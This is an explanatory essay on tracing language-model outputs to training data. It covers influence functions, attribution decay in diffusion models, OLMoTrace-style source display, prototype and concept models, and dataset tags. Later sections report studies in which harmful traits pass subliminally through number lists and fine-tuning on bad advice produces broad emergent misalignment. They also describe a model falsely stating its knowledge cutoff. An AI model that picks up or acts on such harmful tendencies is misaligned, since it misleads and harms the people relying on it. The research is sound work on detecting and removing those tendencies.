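Gradients also spread the effect of one example thinly over billions of parameters, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* They hid harmful examples in a large set of harmless ones and fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 on the mixture. On average, only 0.1% of the ten examples that the influence function ranked highest were harmful. The figure rose to 99.6% when they instead compared the model's internal activity and the changes to that activity that would make the answer more likely. But harmful examples stand out from harmless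 ones, so this is weaker evidence that the method could find one misleading conversation among thousands of similar ones.

Another obstacle is that developers train a model in stages, each with its own objective. Mo and colleagues warn that attribution scores can become unstable when the objective and data mixture change between stages. For example, in the one-parameter model with training examples 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, pretraining gives θ = 4, the mean. If fine-tuning then moves θ halfway towards 8, the finished model has θ = 6.

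| Number missing from pretraining | θ after pretraining | θ after fine-tuning | True change | Change predicted from the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.25 | −0.75 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 6.375 | +0.375 | +1.0 |

The 10 mattered twice as much as the 1, but the influence formula ranks the 1 higher because it compares each number with the final value of 6, which fine-tuning has moved away from the 1 and towards the 10.

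A method that follows both stages would get the order right. Reinforcement learning is harder to follow because the model generates the answers it trains on. If a document had been missing from pretraining, the model might have written different answers and received different rewards, so the developer can't remove the document and hold the later training data constant.

### When no single example matters

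Better methods and more computing power could in principle solve all of these problems. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, consider existing attribution methods too unreliable for real use. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, ask whether there is always a responsible example to find. They studied diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They argue that when such a model is trained on enough data, the influence of any one item may be too small to find.

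They tested this with a model whose parts they could switch off. Their "diffusion ensemble" consists of many diffusion models, each trained separately on a different part of the data. To generate an image, the ensemble averages its members' predictions at every step. To remove a training image, the researchers switch off every member that trained on it. The remaining members never trained on it, so they don't need to be retrained.

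The members must be able to lose one image without losing any others. Imagine four members and six images, with each image assigned to a different pair of members:

| Image | Members trained on it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 |

Switching off members 1 and 2 removes A. The remaining members, 3 and 4, have between them trained on B, C, D, E and F. The number of possible assignments grows quickly, and with 20 members and ten assigned to each image, there are 184,756 possible assignments, more than the images in the researchers' largest training set.

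For each generated image, Dai and Gifford removed each item of training data in turn and reran the ensemble with the same random noise and the same prompt, if any. The counterfactual radius is the distance between the original image and the most different image produced by these reruns. A small radius means no single removal changes the image much. They measured distance pixel by pixel and with OpenCLIP, a model used to compare what images depict.

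They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothing, objects, faces and art. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law:

average radius ≈ a × (number of training images)^(−b)

If b were 0.25, for example, a training set 16 times as large would halve the radius. The fitted curves explained 85% of the variation in pixel distance and 59% of the variation in content, both on logarithmic scales. The researchers call this shrinkage attribution decay, meaning that a single training item matters less to any one output as the training set grows.

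Removing an image changed the outputs less as the training set grew, and not only because each image was a smaller share of the data. The researchers divided the digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, or about 1% of the data. Removing about 85 digits from 8,192 changed the outputs less than removing two or three from 256. The decay also persisted when the researchers used text prompts, or trained the smaller and larger ensembles for the same number of passes.

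Another objection is that an average over many members may depend less on any one image than an ordinary diffusion model does. To test this, the researchers trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch: one on 256 digits, one on 1,024 digits, and 1,280 that each left out a single digit from one of those sets. The radius again shrank with more data. This is good evidence that the ensembles did not create the effect, but only for very small training sets. In MIT's press release, Gifford calls the switch-off method exact. It is exact for the ensemble, but commercial image generators are not built this way.

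In the extreme case, removing any one item leaves the output unchanged. The researchers trained an ensemble on digits in pure black and white, where two images can match exactly, and generated 3,731 samples. For 14 of these, the image was identical whichever item the researchers removed.

They also tested the common practice of attributing an output to the training image it most resembles. If the output still most resembles that image after the image is removed from training, the attribution was probably wrong. Random variation can also change the closest match, so they adjusted for how often it stayed the same when they removed an unrelated image. For example, if the match stayed the same in 60% of cases after they removed the matched image and in 80% after they removed an unrelated one, the false attribution rate would be 60/80, or 75%. In their tests, this rate rose with the size of the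 training set.

Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution is practically impossible for today's commercial diffusion models. That is an extrapolation, since some commercial models train on about a billion images, thousands of times more than their largest ensemble did. They did not test language models, and MIT's press release, *When AI art has no author* (2026), calls it an open question whether the decay occurs there. The researchers expect the decay in other kinds of models because they suspect it comes from repetition in the data. Text contains repetition, but it also contains facts that appear in only one document, such as a small lender's fee, and a model's answers about those may remain easy to attribute.

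### Does "removal changes nothing" mean "not responsible"?

In the press release, Dai reasons that if removing an item leaves the output unchanged, the item did not affect the output. If this holds for every item in turn, it makes little sense to attribute the output to "any one of them". The conclusion is sound if it means that no single item was necessary, but items that were not individually necessary may still have contributed.

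Suppose ten of the firm's conversations state that early repayment is free. Adding the first one to the training set raises the rate of false answers from 0% to 30%, and each additional one halves the remaining gap to 60%. With k of them in the training set, the rate is 60 × (1 − ½ᵏ) percent.

| Conversations left in training | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59.94% |
| 9 | 59.88% |
| 5 | 58.13% |
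| 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing any one of the ten conversations lowers the rate of false answers by 0.06 percentage points, which no realistic test would detect, but removing all ten eliminates the error. The ten separate effects add up to about 0.6 points, 1% of the effect of the group. Testing the conversations one by one would therefore fail to identify any of them as a cause of the false answers.

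Dai and Gifford cite a 1973 paper by the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers have long known that cases with more than one sufficient cause are awkward for such tests. Suppose two people each drop a lit match in a dry barn, and either match would have burned it down. Neither match was necessary, but few people would conclude that neither person caused the fire.

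The paper is more careful on this point than the press release. It limits its claim to attribution to a single image, person or artist, and allows that a larger group may still be traceable. It suggests that the features a model learns are spread redundantly through the training data, so other items make up for any one that is missing. If this is right, attribution decay is better evidence that many sources share responsibility than that no source is responsible.

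The choice of unit therefore affects the answer. As Dai and Gifford note, anyone could treat the whole training set as one unit and always be correct in attributing the output to it, but this would be useless. At the other extreme, a company could divide its data so finely that no part ever seemed to matter. The firm's earlier retraining test used a more informative unit, the conversations from the years without a fee, which the firm could do something about.

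The firm knew which group to suspect because it had the dates. Without a suspected group, it would face nearly 3 × 10³⁶ possible sets of ten conversations from 20,000. The influence formula is also less accurate for groups because it relies on a straight-line approximation, and the error from that approximation grew sharply in Bae and colleagues' tests as they removed more data. *GUDA*, a method for diffusion models, estimates the effect of removing a whole group, such as an artistic style, by briefly training the finished model further instead of retraining it from scratch. Testing a suspected group this way takes less computation, but someone still has to define the group.

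### What removing a whole artist adds

For some of their ensembles, Dai and Gifford removed larger units of training data. Each removal took out every picture of one person for six ensembles trained on photographs of people, and every work by one artist for two trained on art. The radius was again smaller with more data.

In one example, the ensemble had trained on 1,336 artworks, and the training image closest to its output was a fifteenth-century painting that may be by Robert Campin. Removing all of Campin's work changed the output considerably. In another, the ensemble had trained on 50,000 artworks, and the closest match was a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the output largely unchanged.

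If the researchers had removed only one landscape by Jones, the model could have learned the same features from his others. They removed those too, so whatever the model needed was also available in other artists' work. The result also matters outside the laboratory because it concerns artists, who can ask for credit or payment, rather than single images.

But if Jones was dispensable, eighteenth-century landscape painters as a group may not have been. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary by the image-licensing consultant Paul Melcher, raises a related problem with web data. A work can survive in reproductions, crops and descriptions after its file is deleted. Removing everything filed under an artist's name would miss copies that other people posted without the name.

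The artist-level evidence also comes from only two ensembles. The tests with text prompts used photographs of celebrities, so they do not cover requests for a picture in the style of a named painter. The output would then depend on what the model learned about that painter, and removing the painter's work could matter far more than it did for Jones.

### Memorised items

Models sometimes reproduce a training item almost exactly, and those outputs still need to be traced despite attribution decay. Dai and Gifford cite earlier research in which diffusion models trained on about a billion images produced near-identical copies of training images roughly once in a million outputs. At that rate, a service generating 20 million images a day would produce about 20 near-copies daily. The power law is based on averages over a hundred samples, which would almost certainly include no near-copies.

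Removing a memorised item from the training data should change the output if the item appears only once, but if it appears 200 times, removing one copy may change nothing, even though the output plainly comes from that item. The developer then has to find all 200 copies and test the effect of removing them together. Resemblance is strong evidence in this case, because a long passage or a detailed photograph is unlikely to match by chance.

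Developers often remove duplicates from their data to reduce memorisation. Dai and Gifford suggest that this could also make outputs easier to attribute, because fewer copies would remain to make up for a missing item, but they have not tested the idea. Removing duplicates would also catch only the copies that software can recognise, so pages that repeat the same false claim in different words would remain.

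A company could also use their method to avoid attributable outputs by generating several images, calculating each one's radius, and releasing only those with a small radius. Gifford says companies should do this to show that they are not copying individual works. Melcher doubts that an untraceable model should count as a success for compliance. The selection would usefully screen out near-copies of a single work, but it could also pass an image that depended heavily on 50 artists with similar styles.

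### Causes that a reader cannot see

Unlike in the cases so far, an investigator can read the right training examples and see nothing suspicious. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed one model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such increase.

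Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, and it also transmits harmful traits. They used a teacher that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were then harmful, roughly ten times the rate for control students. When a student was trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead, about 8% of its answers were harmful, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

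For example, suppose a model has two parameters. The first affects both its preference for owls and the numbers it writes, and the second affects only the numbers. Teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the instruction to love owls has the same effect as adding 2 to the teacher's first parameter and 1 to its second. If the numbers depend equally on both parameters, the teacher's numerical output differs from the student's by 2 + 1 = 3. A training step that reduces this difference might add 0.3 to each of the student's parameters. This brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's, but it also increases the student's preference for owls.

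Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step. Training the student for one small step to imitate the teacher, on any data, then can't move the student away from the teacher's change, and almost always moves it at least partly in the same direction.

The proof requires a shared starting point, and in their experiments the trait passed only between models with the same or closely matched origins. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found weaker transfer between small models with different starting parameters, training data and designs. They counted a student as affected if it preferred the animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students were affected, and the probability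 of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, 19% were affected, typically by less than one point.

Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a small set of added parameters, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's parameters.

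An investigator who searched the student's training data for owls would find only numbers. A model can't find the preference by reading the data either. When Cloud and colleagues put the data into a model's prompt instead of training on it, the preference for owls did not increase. Retraining does reveal the cause, because students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers don't acquire the preference. But the investigator has to suspect the whole dataset, since no single list of numbers necessarily stands out.

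Statistical tests may give some warning. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared just as often as in the teacher's output. In one family of models, the random lists still transmitted 40 to 92% of the preference, so much of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number. A program could look for that signal by comparing those frequencies with the original model's. In another family, the random lists transmitted only 5 to 36%, so this check could miss most of the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found traces of some teachers' traits in the gradients of the training data, which may offer another way to audit that data.

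These experiments tested preferences and harmful tendencies, not a specific factual error like the loan assistant's. But if the fine-tuning firm used the old assistant to write practice conversations for a new one built on the same base model, deleting every mention of early repayment might not keep the error out. The firm should record which model wrote each conversation, so it can retrain without that model's text if the error returns.

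## Can users be shown the documents behind an output?

A supporting document is a training document that contains or resembles what an output says, whether or not it caused the output. The student models' preference for owls came from training on lists of numbers, but it had no supporting document because the lists never mentioned owls. Conversely, a sentence about free early repayment may appear on hundreds of web pages that made no measurable difference to what the loan assistant told its customers.

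Finding supporting documents takes far less computation than measuring influence, because it needs only a search. Some systems are fast enough to show the results beside an answer. Users are likely to assume that a document shown there is the source of the answer, so it matters how the system found it.

### Word-for-word matches in trillions of tokens

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released OLMoTrace for its OLMo language models in April 2025. When a user clicks a button below an answer, OLMoTrace highlights passages in the answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and lists documents that contain them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, call it the first system to do this in real time for a full training set of trillions of tokens. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including data from fine-tuning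 and reinforcement learning.

Reading all of that for every answer would take far too long. OLMoTrace instead uses infini-gram, a search engine built on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For the text "repay early and repay in full", the sorted list is:

| Starting word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 3rd | and repay in full |
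| 2nd | early and repay in full |
| 6th | full |
| 5th | in full |
| 1st | repay early and repay in full |
| 4th | repay in full |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, as both occurrences of "repay" are here. To find them, a program looks at the middle entry, works out which half of the list the phrase belongs in, and repeats the step on that half. Ai2 splits its index into 12 parts, and about 40 steps are enough to search each part.

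The same search finds the longest match for a phrase that isn't in the text. "Repay in cash" would fall between the last two rows. The row that shares the most opening words with it must be one of those two, so the program compares only them. The first shares one word and the second shares two, so the longest match is "repay in". OLMoTrace runs this search from every word of the answer in parallel. It keeps matches that consist of whole words, stay within one sentence and are not part of a longer match.

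Liu and colleagues timed the system on 98 answers averaging 458 tokens. It took 4.46 seconds per answer on a server without graphics processors.

Most answers contain too many matches to display, so OLMoTrace keeps the least probable ones. It estimates a passage's probability by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Ten tokens that each make up a hundredth of the data give 10⁻²⁰, while four that each make up a millionth give 10⁻²⁴, so the shorter passage ranks higher. The number of passages it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, picking them at random if there are more, and uses the keyword formula BM25 to rank them by how well they match the whole question and answer.

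### What users do with the matches

Users can check facts against the training documents that match an output. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace displayed training documents with the same words. For most pretraining documents, the user can see the address of the original web page and judge whether to trust it. Matches can also show that a phrase that seems original is borrowed. The line "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story matched hobbit fan fiction, and one line of the calculation in a solution to a competition problem appeared verbatim in the data from the later training stages.

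Ai2 has used OLMoTrace to look for the cause of an error. Its 13-billion-parameter model gave users August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) reports that Ai2 used the tool to find the false date in examples from the later training stages. Ai2 then removed statements about cutoff dates from the corresponding data for its 32-billion-parameter model. The explanation is convincing because the examples contain the specific false date and the pretraining data could not have justified it. But the post does not report that Ai2 retrained the 13-billion-parameter model without those examples, which would have settled whether they caused the error.

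Many other matches are less informative. The passages that OLMoTrace selects average only 10.4 tokens, according to Liu's *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (2025), so they are often stock phrases. In an evaluation by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o rated 63% of the first-ranked documents, and 55% of the top five, as being on the right topic. GPT-4o's ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's on an earlier version.

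The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, describes trying OLMoTrace after asking a newer model for a conference biography of himself. The biography falsely stated that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the words "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about another man, and none of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with Willison. The model may have learned from such pages how biographies usually begin, but they don't explain the false claims.

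Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence or citations for it. Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior director at Ai2, likewise told GeekWire that "scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though she finds the connection intuitive when the model has seen the same words in training. Her intuition is reasonable for a long and unusual passage, but much less so for a phrase of ten common words.

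### Why the corpus has to be open

A company that keeps its training data secret could still run OLMoTrace, because the tool only requires access to that data. But the company would then be showing users pieces of that text, including any copyrighted or personal material, and users couldn't check whether the index covered everything the model was trained on. Few developers publish their training data, so the tool remains limited to a small group of models.

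Storage is becoming less of an obstacle. Liu's dissertation describes infini-gram mini, a compressed index that takes up about a twelfth of the space, which the researchers used to index 83 terabytes of text. Exact matching also works on other open collections. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) presents SimpleTrace, a similar tool, and tests it with 360 passages copied from documents in three collections. It retrieved the original document for 357 of them. The other three passages appeared in more than ten documents, and everything the tool retrieved for them contained the text. This confirms that the search works for copied text, but a model usually rewords what it has learned.

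### Searching by meaning

Exact matching misses documents that make the same claim in other words, and it returns documents that share some wording but don't make the claim. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, asked an OLMo model about vicarious trauma, the distress people can develop from helping trauma victims. The answer listed symptoms "such as anxiety, depression, burnout". OLMoTrace matched parts of that sentence to documents about nicotine and caffeine, perfectionism, and the mental health of doctors.

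InfiniSearch gets around this by having a language model suggest related terms, such as "compassion fatigue". It searches the infini-gram index for combinations of these terms, and smaller models then rank the results by meaning. The researchers split a paragraph of the answer into 11 claims, found about 180 documents for each, and ranked these together with OLMoTrace's documents. On average, the best OLMoTrace document for a claim ranked about 85th. The top documents from InfiniSearch were mostly about vicarious trauma and generally supported the claims, although one about concussion ranked 20th.

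This was a single question, and the ranking favored closeness in meaning, which InfiniSearch is designed to find. InfiniSearch is also slow. On a test collection less than a hundredth the size of OLMo's corpus, its first stage took a median of 33 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for an ordinary keyword search.

More relevant documents are better for checking a claim, but they did not necessarily do more to make the model produce it. The page about nicotine may have helped teach the model to follow "symptoms such as" with "anxiety", while a page about vicarious trauma may have repeated facts the model had already learned from many other pages. When researchers tested influence methods on facts, many of the highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected. A search by meaning would tend to rank such sentences low.

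### A test with invented articles

Researchers can't measure how well a search finds the right document unless they know which document is right. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) therefore created a test called FakeWiki. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist, then further trained nine open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on these articles. They asked each model five short questions per article and used different methods to rank the documents that might support its answers.

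They also wrote several variants of each article. Paraphrases, which kept the facts but changed the wording, counted as correct. Decoys, which the researchers call anti-documents, counted as wrong. These kept the topic, the names and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that looks only for similar text should therefore rank the decoys high.

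The questions also came in five forms: plain, with words replaced by unrelated ones according to a key, inside a role-play scenario, surrounded by irrelevant text, and asked indirectly. The researchers compared 11 existing search methods with two of their own. SteerFuse combines a text search with a check of whether reading a document moves the model's internal activity in a direction that favours the words of the answer. ScoringModel is a small network trained to place answers close to their sources and away from decoys. The researchers trained it on the answers for 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

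The table gives the percentage of answers for which a correct document was among the ten highest-ranked, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
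| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The first column favors the existing methods, because the researchers chose the best of the 11 separately for each model and form of question. ScoringModel still beat the best existing method in 41 of 45 combinations. But ScoringModel averaged only 52.2%, so an auditor who read all ten documents would miss the right one almost half the time. For indirect questions, the auditor would miss it more than 80% of the time.

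Short answers provide little text to search with. With Llama 3.1 8B and plain questions, one of the stronger existing methods found a correct document for 4% of answers when it searched with the answer alone, and for 33% when it also used the question. Much of that success therefore came from identifying the topic the user asked about, which requires no information about the model.

FakeWiki comes closer to testing causes than a search of the real web does. Its entities are invented, so a model that answers correctly has almost certainly learned the fact from the article or one of its variants. But the test doesn't distinguish between those variants, and the researchers did not remove an article and retrain the model to see whether its answer changed. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank doesn't definitively show that a document caused the output.

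ScoringModel would also be harder to use outside the laboratory. It learns from answers whose sources are already known, and nobody has a list of such answers for an ordinary pretraining corpus. A fact may also appear thousands of times in a real corpus, so there may be no single right document to find.

### Predictions made from prototypes

The systems described so far add a search to a finished model. PRISM, from the company Guide Labs, instead changes the model's output layer so that each prediction comes with a link to the training data. Ley and Adebayo (2025) trained PRISM models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters.

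Before a language model predicts a token, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its internal state. PRISM compares this state with a set of prototypes, which are learned patterns that each stand for a cluster of similar places in the training data. The largest model has 16,384 of them. It keeps only the few most similar prototypes and calculates the score of each possible next token as

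score = sum of (similarity to prototype × prototype's score for the token) + remainder

The remainder covers whatever the prototypes miss. Suppose a model is choosing the word after "repay early without a". One prototype stands for loan terms, has a similarity of 0.6 and gives "charge" a score of 10, so it contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6. Another stands for legal boilerplate and contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If the remainder is 0.8, the total score for "charge" is 8, and the prototype for loan terms supplies three-quarters of it. The model computes all of this in the same forward pass that makes the prediction, so the attribution needs no gradients and no search of the corpus.

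During training, one loss term pulls each prototype towards some place in the training text, and another pulls every place in the text towards some prototype. The researchers then scan the training data once and store the snippets closest to each prototype, so a user can trace a word to its prototypes and then to the snippets.

The first of these two links is exact, and the researchers show that it is also causal, since strengthening or weakening a prototype changes what the model writes. But the formula would be exact for any set of prototypes, because the remainder makes up the difference. The prototypes therefore explain more of the output when the remainder is smaller.

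Prototypes are linked to snippets only by similarity. Ley and Adebayo found that scanning more than about 1% of the training data for close snippets hardly improved the similarity. Stopping there saves time, but the finding also suggests that many other snippets would have served equally well, so deleting the displayed ones might leave the prototype unchanged. The researchers clamped prototypes but did not remove training data, so their experiments don't settle this.

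The prototypes can also be too general to help a user. Slightly more than half of those in the largest model represent word forms and grammar. *Prototype Language Models* (2026), a later paper on PRISM, describes attribution for single tokens and leaves the attribution of whole documents to future work. A customer asking where a false sentence came from would get a different set of prototypes for each word.

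### Interpretable models at eight billion parameters

Guide Labs followed PRISM with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The model calculates its predictions from concepts such as "academic and commercial publishing". The researchers labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,700 such concepts. As in PRISM, each token's score is an exact sum. Steerling-8B adds contributions from the labelled concepts, from other concepts it learned without labels, and from a remainder. A developer can weaken a concept to change the model's behaviour without retraining.

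Steerling-8B links answers to its training data differently. The researchers divided the corpus into about 11 billion passages and used a separate model to turn each into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning. When a user asks for an answer's sources, the system averages Steerling's internal states over part of the answer, uses a small network to convert the average into the same format, and returns the passages with the most similar numbers.

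Madsen and colleagues call this approximate similarity search and describe the result as a proxy for influence rather than "a faithful or causal account". They explain that estimating the effect of removing a training example is intractable at their scale. The distinction matters because the paper presents training data as a third way to attribute an output, alongside concepts and input tokens. Unlike the contributions of concepts, which come from the model's own calculation, the passages come from a search that runs afterward.

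The paper's 96.8% retrieval accuracy is also easy to misread, because it measures only how well the search works after compression. To fit the index into 808 gigabytes, the researchers compressed each list of numbers to a sixty-fourth of its size. They then searched for 1,000 passages taken from the index, and 96.8% of them appeared among their own ten closest results. The compression therefore did little damage to the search. The test did not involve Steerling's answers, so it does not show whether the displayed passages influenced them.

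### Models that name a dataset

With DebugLM, a method by Mo and colleagues, a model tags its answer with the name of a training dataset. The method also works on reworded questions. The researchers wrote 576 new questions that approached the facts in one dataset from different angles, and both of their models gave the right dataset every time.

An answer can draw on more than one dataset, so the researchers asked questions that combined facts from two sources. They generated ten answers to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. The models succeeded in more than 99% of cases. But the measure did not penalise wrong tags, so it doesn't show how many wrongly tagged datasets a developer would have to investigate.

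The same tags can make a model refuse questions on a topic. The researchers trained the models to refuse a question when it followed the tag of its own dataset, and to answer normally when it followed the tag of another. The models refused almost every question from the named dataset and almost none from the others. If the fine-tuning firm had tagged the lender's old conversations, then within minutes of the first complaint it could have made the assistant refuse questions resembling them. The old conversations would still have shaped the parameters, so the refusals would have been a stopgap while the firm retrained the model.

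A tag is less vivid to a user than a document, but it names something that a developer can remove and test. Users must also trust the developer, who could train a model to name a reputable dataset after every answer. Mo and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that nobody knows whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources.

### What traceability costs in performance

The three designs are hard to compare because the researchers measured performance differently.

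| Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 1.6 billion parameters | Ordinary model with the same training data | Average benchmark accuracy 44.7% instead of 45.8%, under 2% more training time |
| Steerling-8B | Open models of similar size | Average benchmark results within about 10% |
| DebugLM on Llama 3 8B | Same training without tags | Average accuracy on the five datasets 73% instead of 61%, but 68% instead of 75% on one of them |
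| DebugLM on Qwen 3 8B | Same training without tags | Average accuracy on the five datasets 85% instead of 53% |

PRISM's comparison is the cleanest, and the loss is small. Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so Steerling-8B's shorter training may explain part of the gap. In smaller experiments with and without the concepts, they found a performance loss that stayed fixed as computation increased. DebugLM's models trained on each example in two forms, with and without a tag. This extra training could explain their apparent gains, which probably don't come from the tags themselves.

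### Citations from a web search

Many chatbots display sources without any access to their training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, a program first searches for documents and then gives them to the model with the question, as the lender's software did with its fee documents. OLMoTrace searches only after the model has finished, so the documents it finds can have affected the answer only through training.

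A retrieved document can therefore be a cause of the answer, and the deployer can test this by replaying the request without it. But the model may ignore the document, as the lender's assistant did with the passage on the 2% fee. A citation can then accompany a claim that came from the model's parameters, or one that the model combined from unrelated pages, as may have happened in the Munich case about Google's search summaries.

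Some products search the web after generating an answer. Liu and colleagues mention a feature in Google's Gemini app that highlights parts of a finished answer and shows similar results from Google Search. These results can help a user check a claim, but they come from the current web, so they may include pages that went online after Google trained the model and cannot have influenced the answer.

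### What a displayed source tells a user

Suppose the lender's provider offered a tool like OLMoTrace, and the customer with the £9,000 loan used it on the sentence "You can repay early without a charge". If the tool displayed a web page with those words, she could conclude that the page was in the training data, provided that she trusted the index, but not that the sentence was true of her own loan, since the page might describe another lender's terms. Even ten such pages could not be counted as independent confirmations, because websites copy from one another.

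She also couldn't conclude that the page had misled the assistant. Suppose the sentence appeared on 297 web pages from pretraining and in three of the lender's old conversations. If ten of those 300 documents were picked at random, there would be a 90% chance that none of them was an old conversation. Yet the retraining test showed that the old conversations caused most of the false answers. Liu's dissertation reports a similar imbalance in the real tool, OLMoTrace, where 96.7% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining and only 2.4% from the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

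The promise could still have come from the training data even if the tool showed no match for it. The old conversations might contain the same promise in different words, or the match might be too common to be among the few that the tool displays.

The customer can best use a displayed page by comparing it with her contract, which would show her the 2% fee before she repaid. The lender's engineer can use the page as a lead, searching the fine-tuning data for a phrase from it. The firm can then remove all the conversations that contain the phrase before retraining.

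## Can harmful behaviour be traced to particular training examples?

Researchers have traced some harmful tendencies to groups of training examples, and confirmed the link by retraining the models without them. Removing the examples often has only a modest effect, and in many of the clearest successes the researchers had planted the bad examples themselves.

A tendency is harder to trace than a single sentence. The lender's engineer can search the fine-tuning data for "without a charge". But if the loan assistant also encouraged customers to borrow more than they could afford, it might use different words every time, and searching for a single phrase wouldn't find the source.

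### From one answer to a tendency

Researchers first choose a number that measures the behaviour, such as the share of 100 test questions on which the model recommends too large a loan. They score every training example by how much it seems to contribute to that number, then remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain the model. For comparison, they retrain separately with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because training on less data can weaken a behaviour whichever examples are missing. Training on only the highest-scoring examples tests whether those are enough to produce the behaviour.

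The influence function needs a gradient, and a count of bad answers doesn't have one. One solution is to have the model write several answers to each question and have a second model score them. The researchers then combine the answers' gradients:

gradient of the behaviour = sum of (question's average score − answer's score) × gradient of the answer's log-probability

Suppose four answers to a question score 8, 6, 1 and 1, with higher scores being better. The average is 4, and subtracting each score from it gives the answers weights of −4, −2, +3 and +3. The combined gradient points towards the bad answers and away from the good ones. Because the weights add up to zero, anything the four answers share, such as being in English, largely cancels out.

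### Removing bad career advice

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers later produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and career advice.

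Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether all bad examples contribute equally to harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model from Ai2, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions on other subjects, such as gender roles and how to put out burning oil, and collected ten answers to each. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 9 for how well they fitted human values, and the researchers counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned. The second model judged more than 95% of the answers to be aligned before fine-tuning, and about 45% to be misaligned afterwards.

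The researchers ranked the examples with EK-FAC, an approximation of the influence function, removed a fifth of them, and retrained the model. They repeated each test 12 times, combining four sets of starting values with three orderings of the data. They ran the same test with WildGuard, a model that classifies text as harmful or safe.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
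| None | About 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Some examples contributed more to misalignment than others, since removing one fifth of them lowered it and removing another fifth raised it. But most of the misalignment remained even after the most effective removal, so a developer could not have fixed this model by deleting its worst thousand examples.

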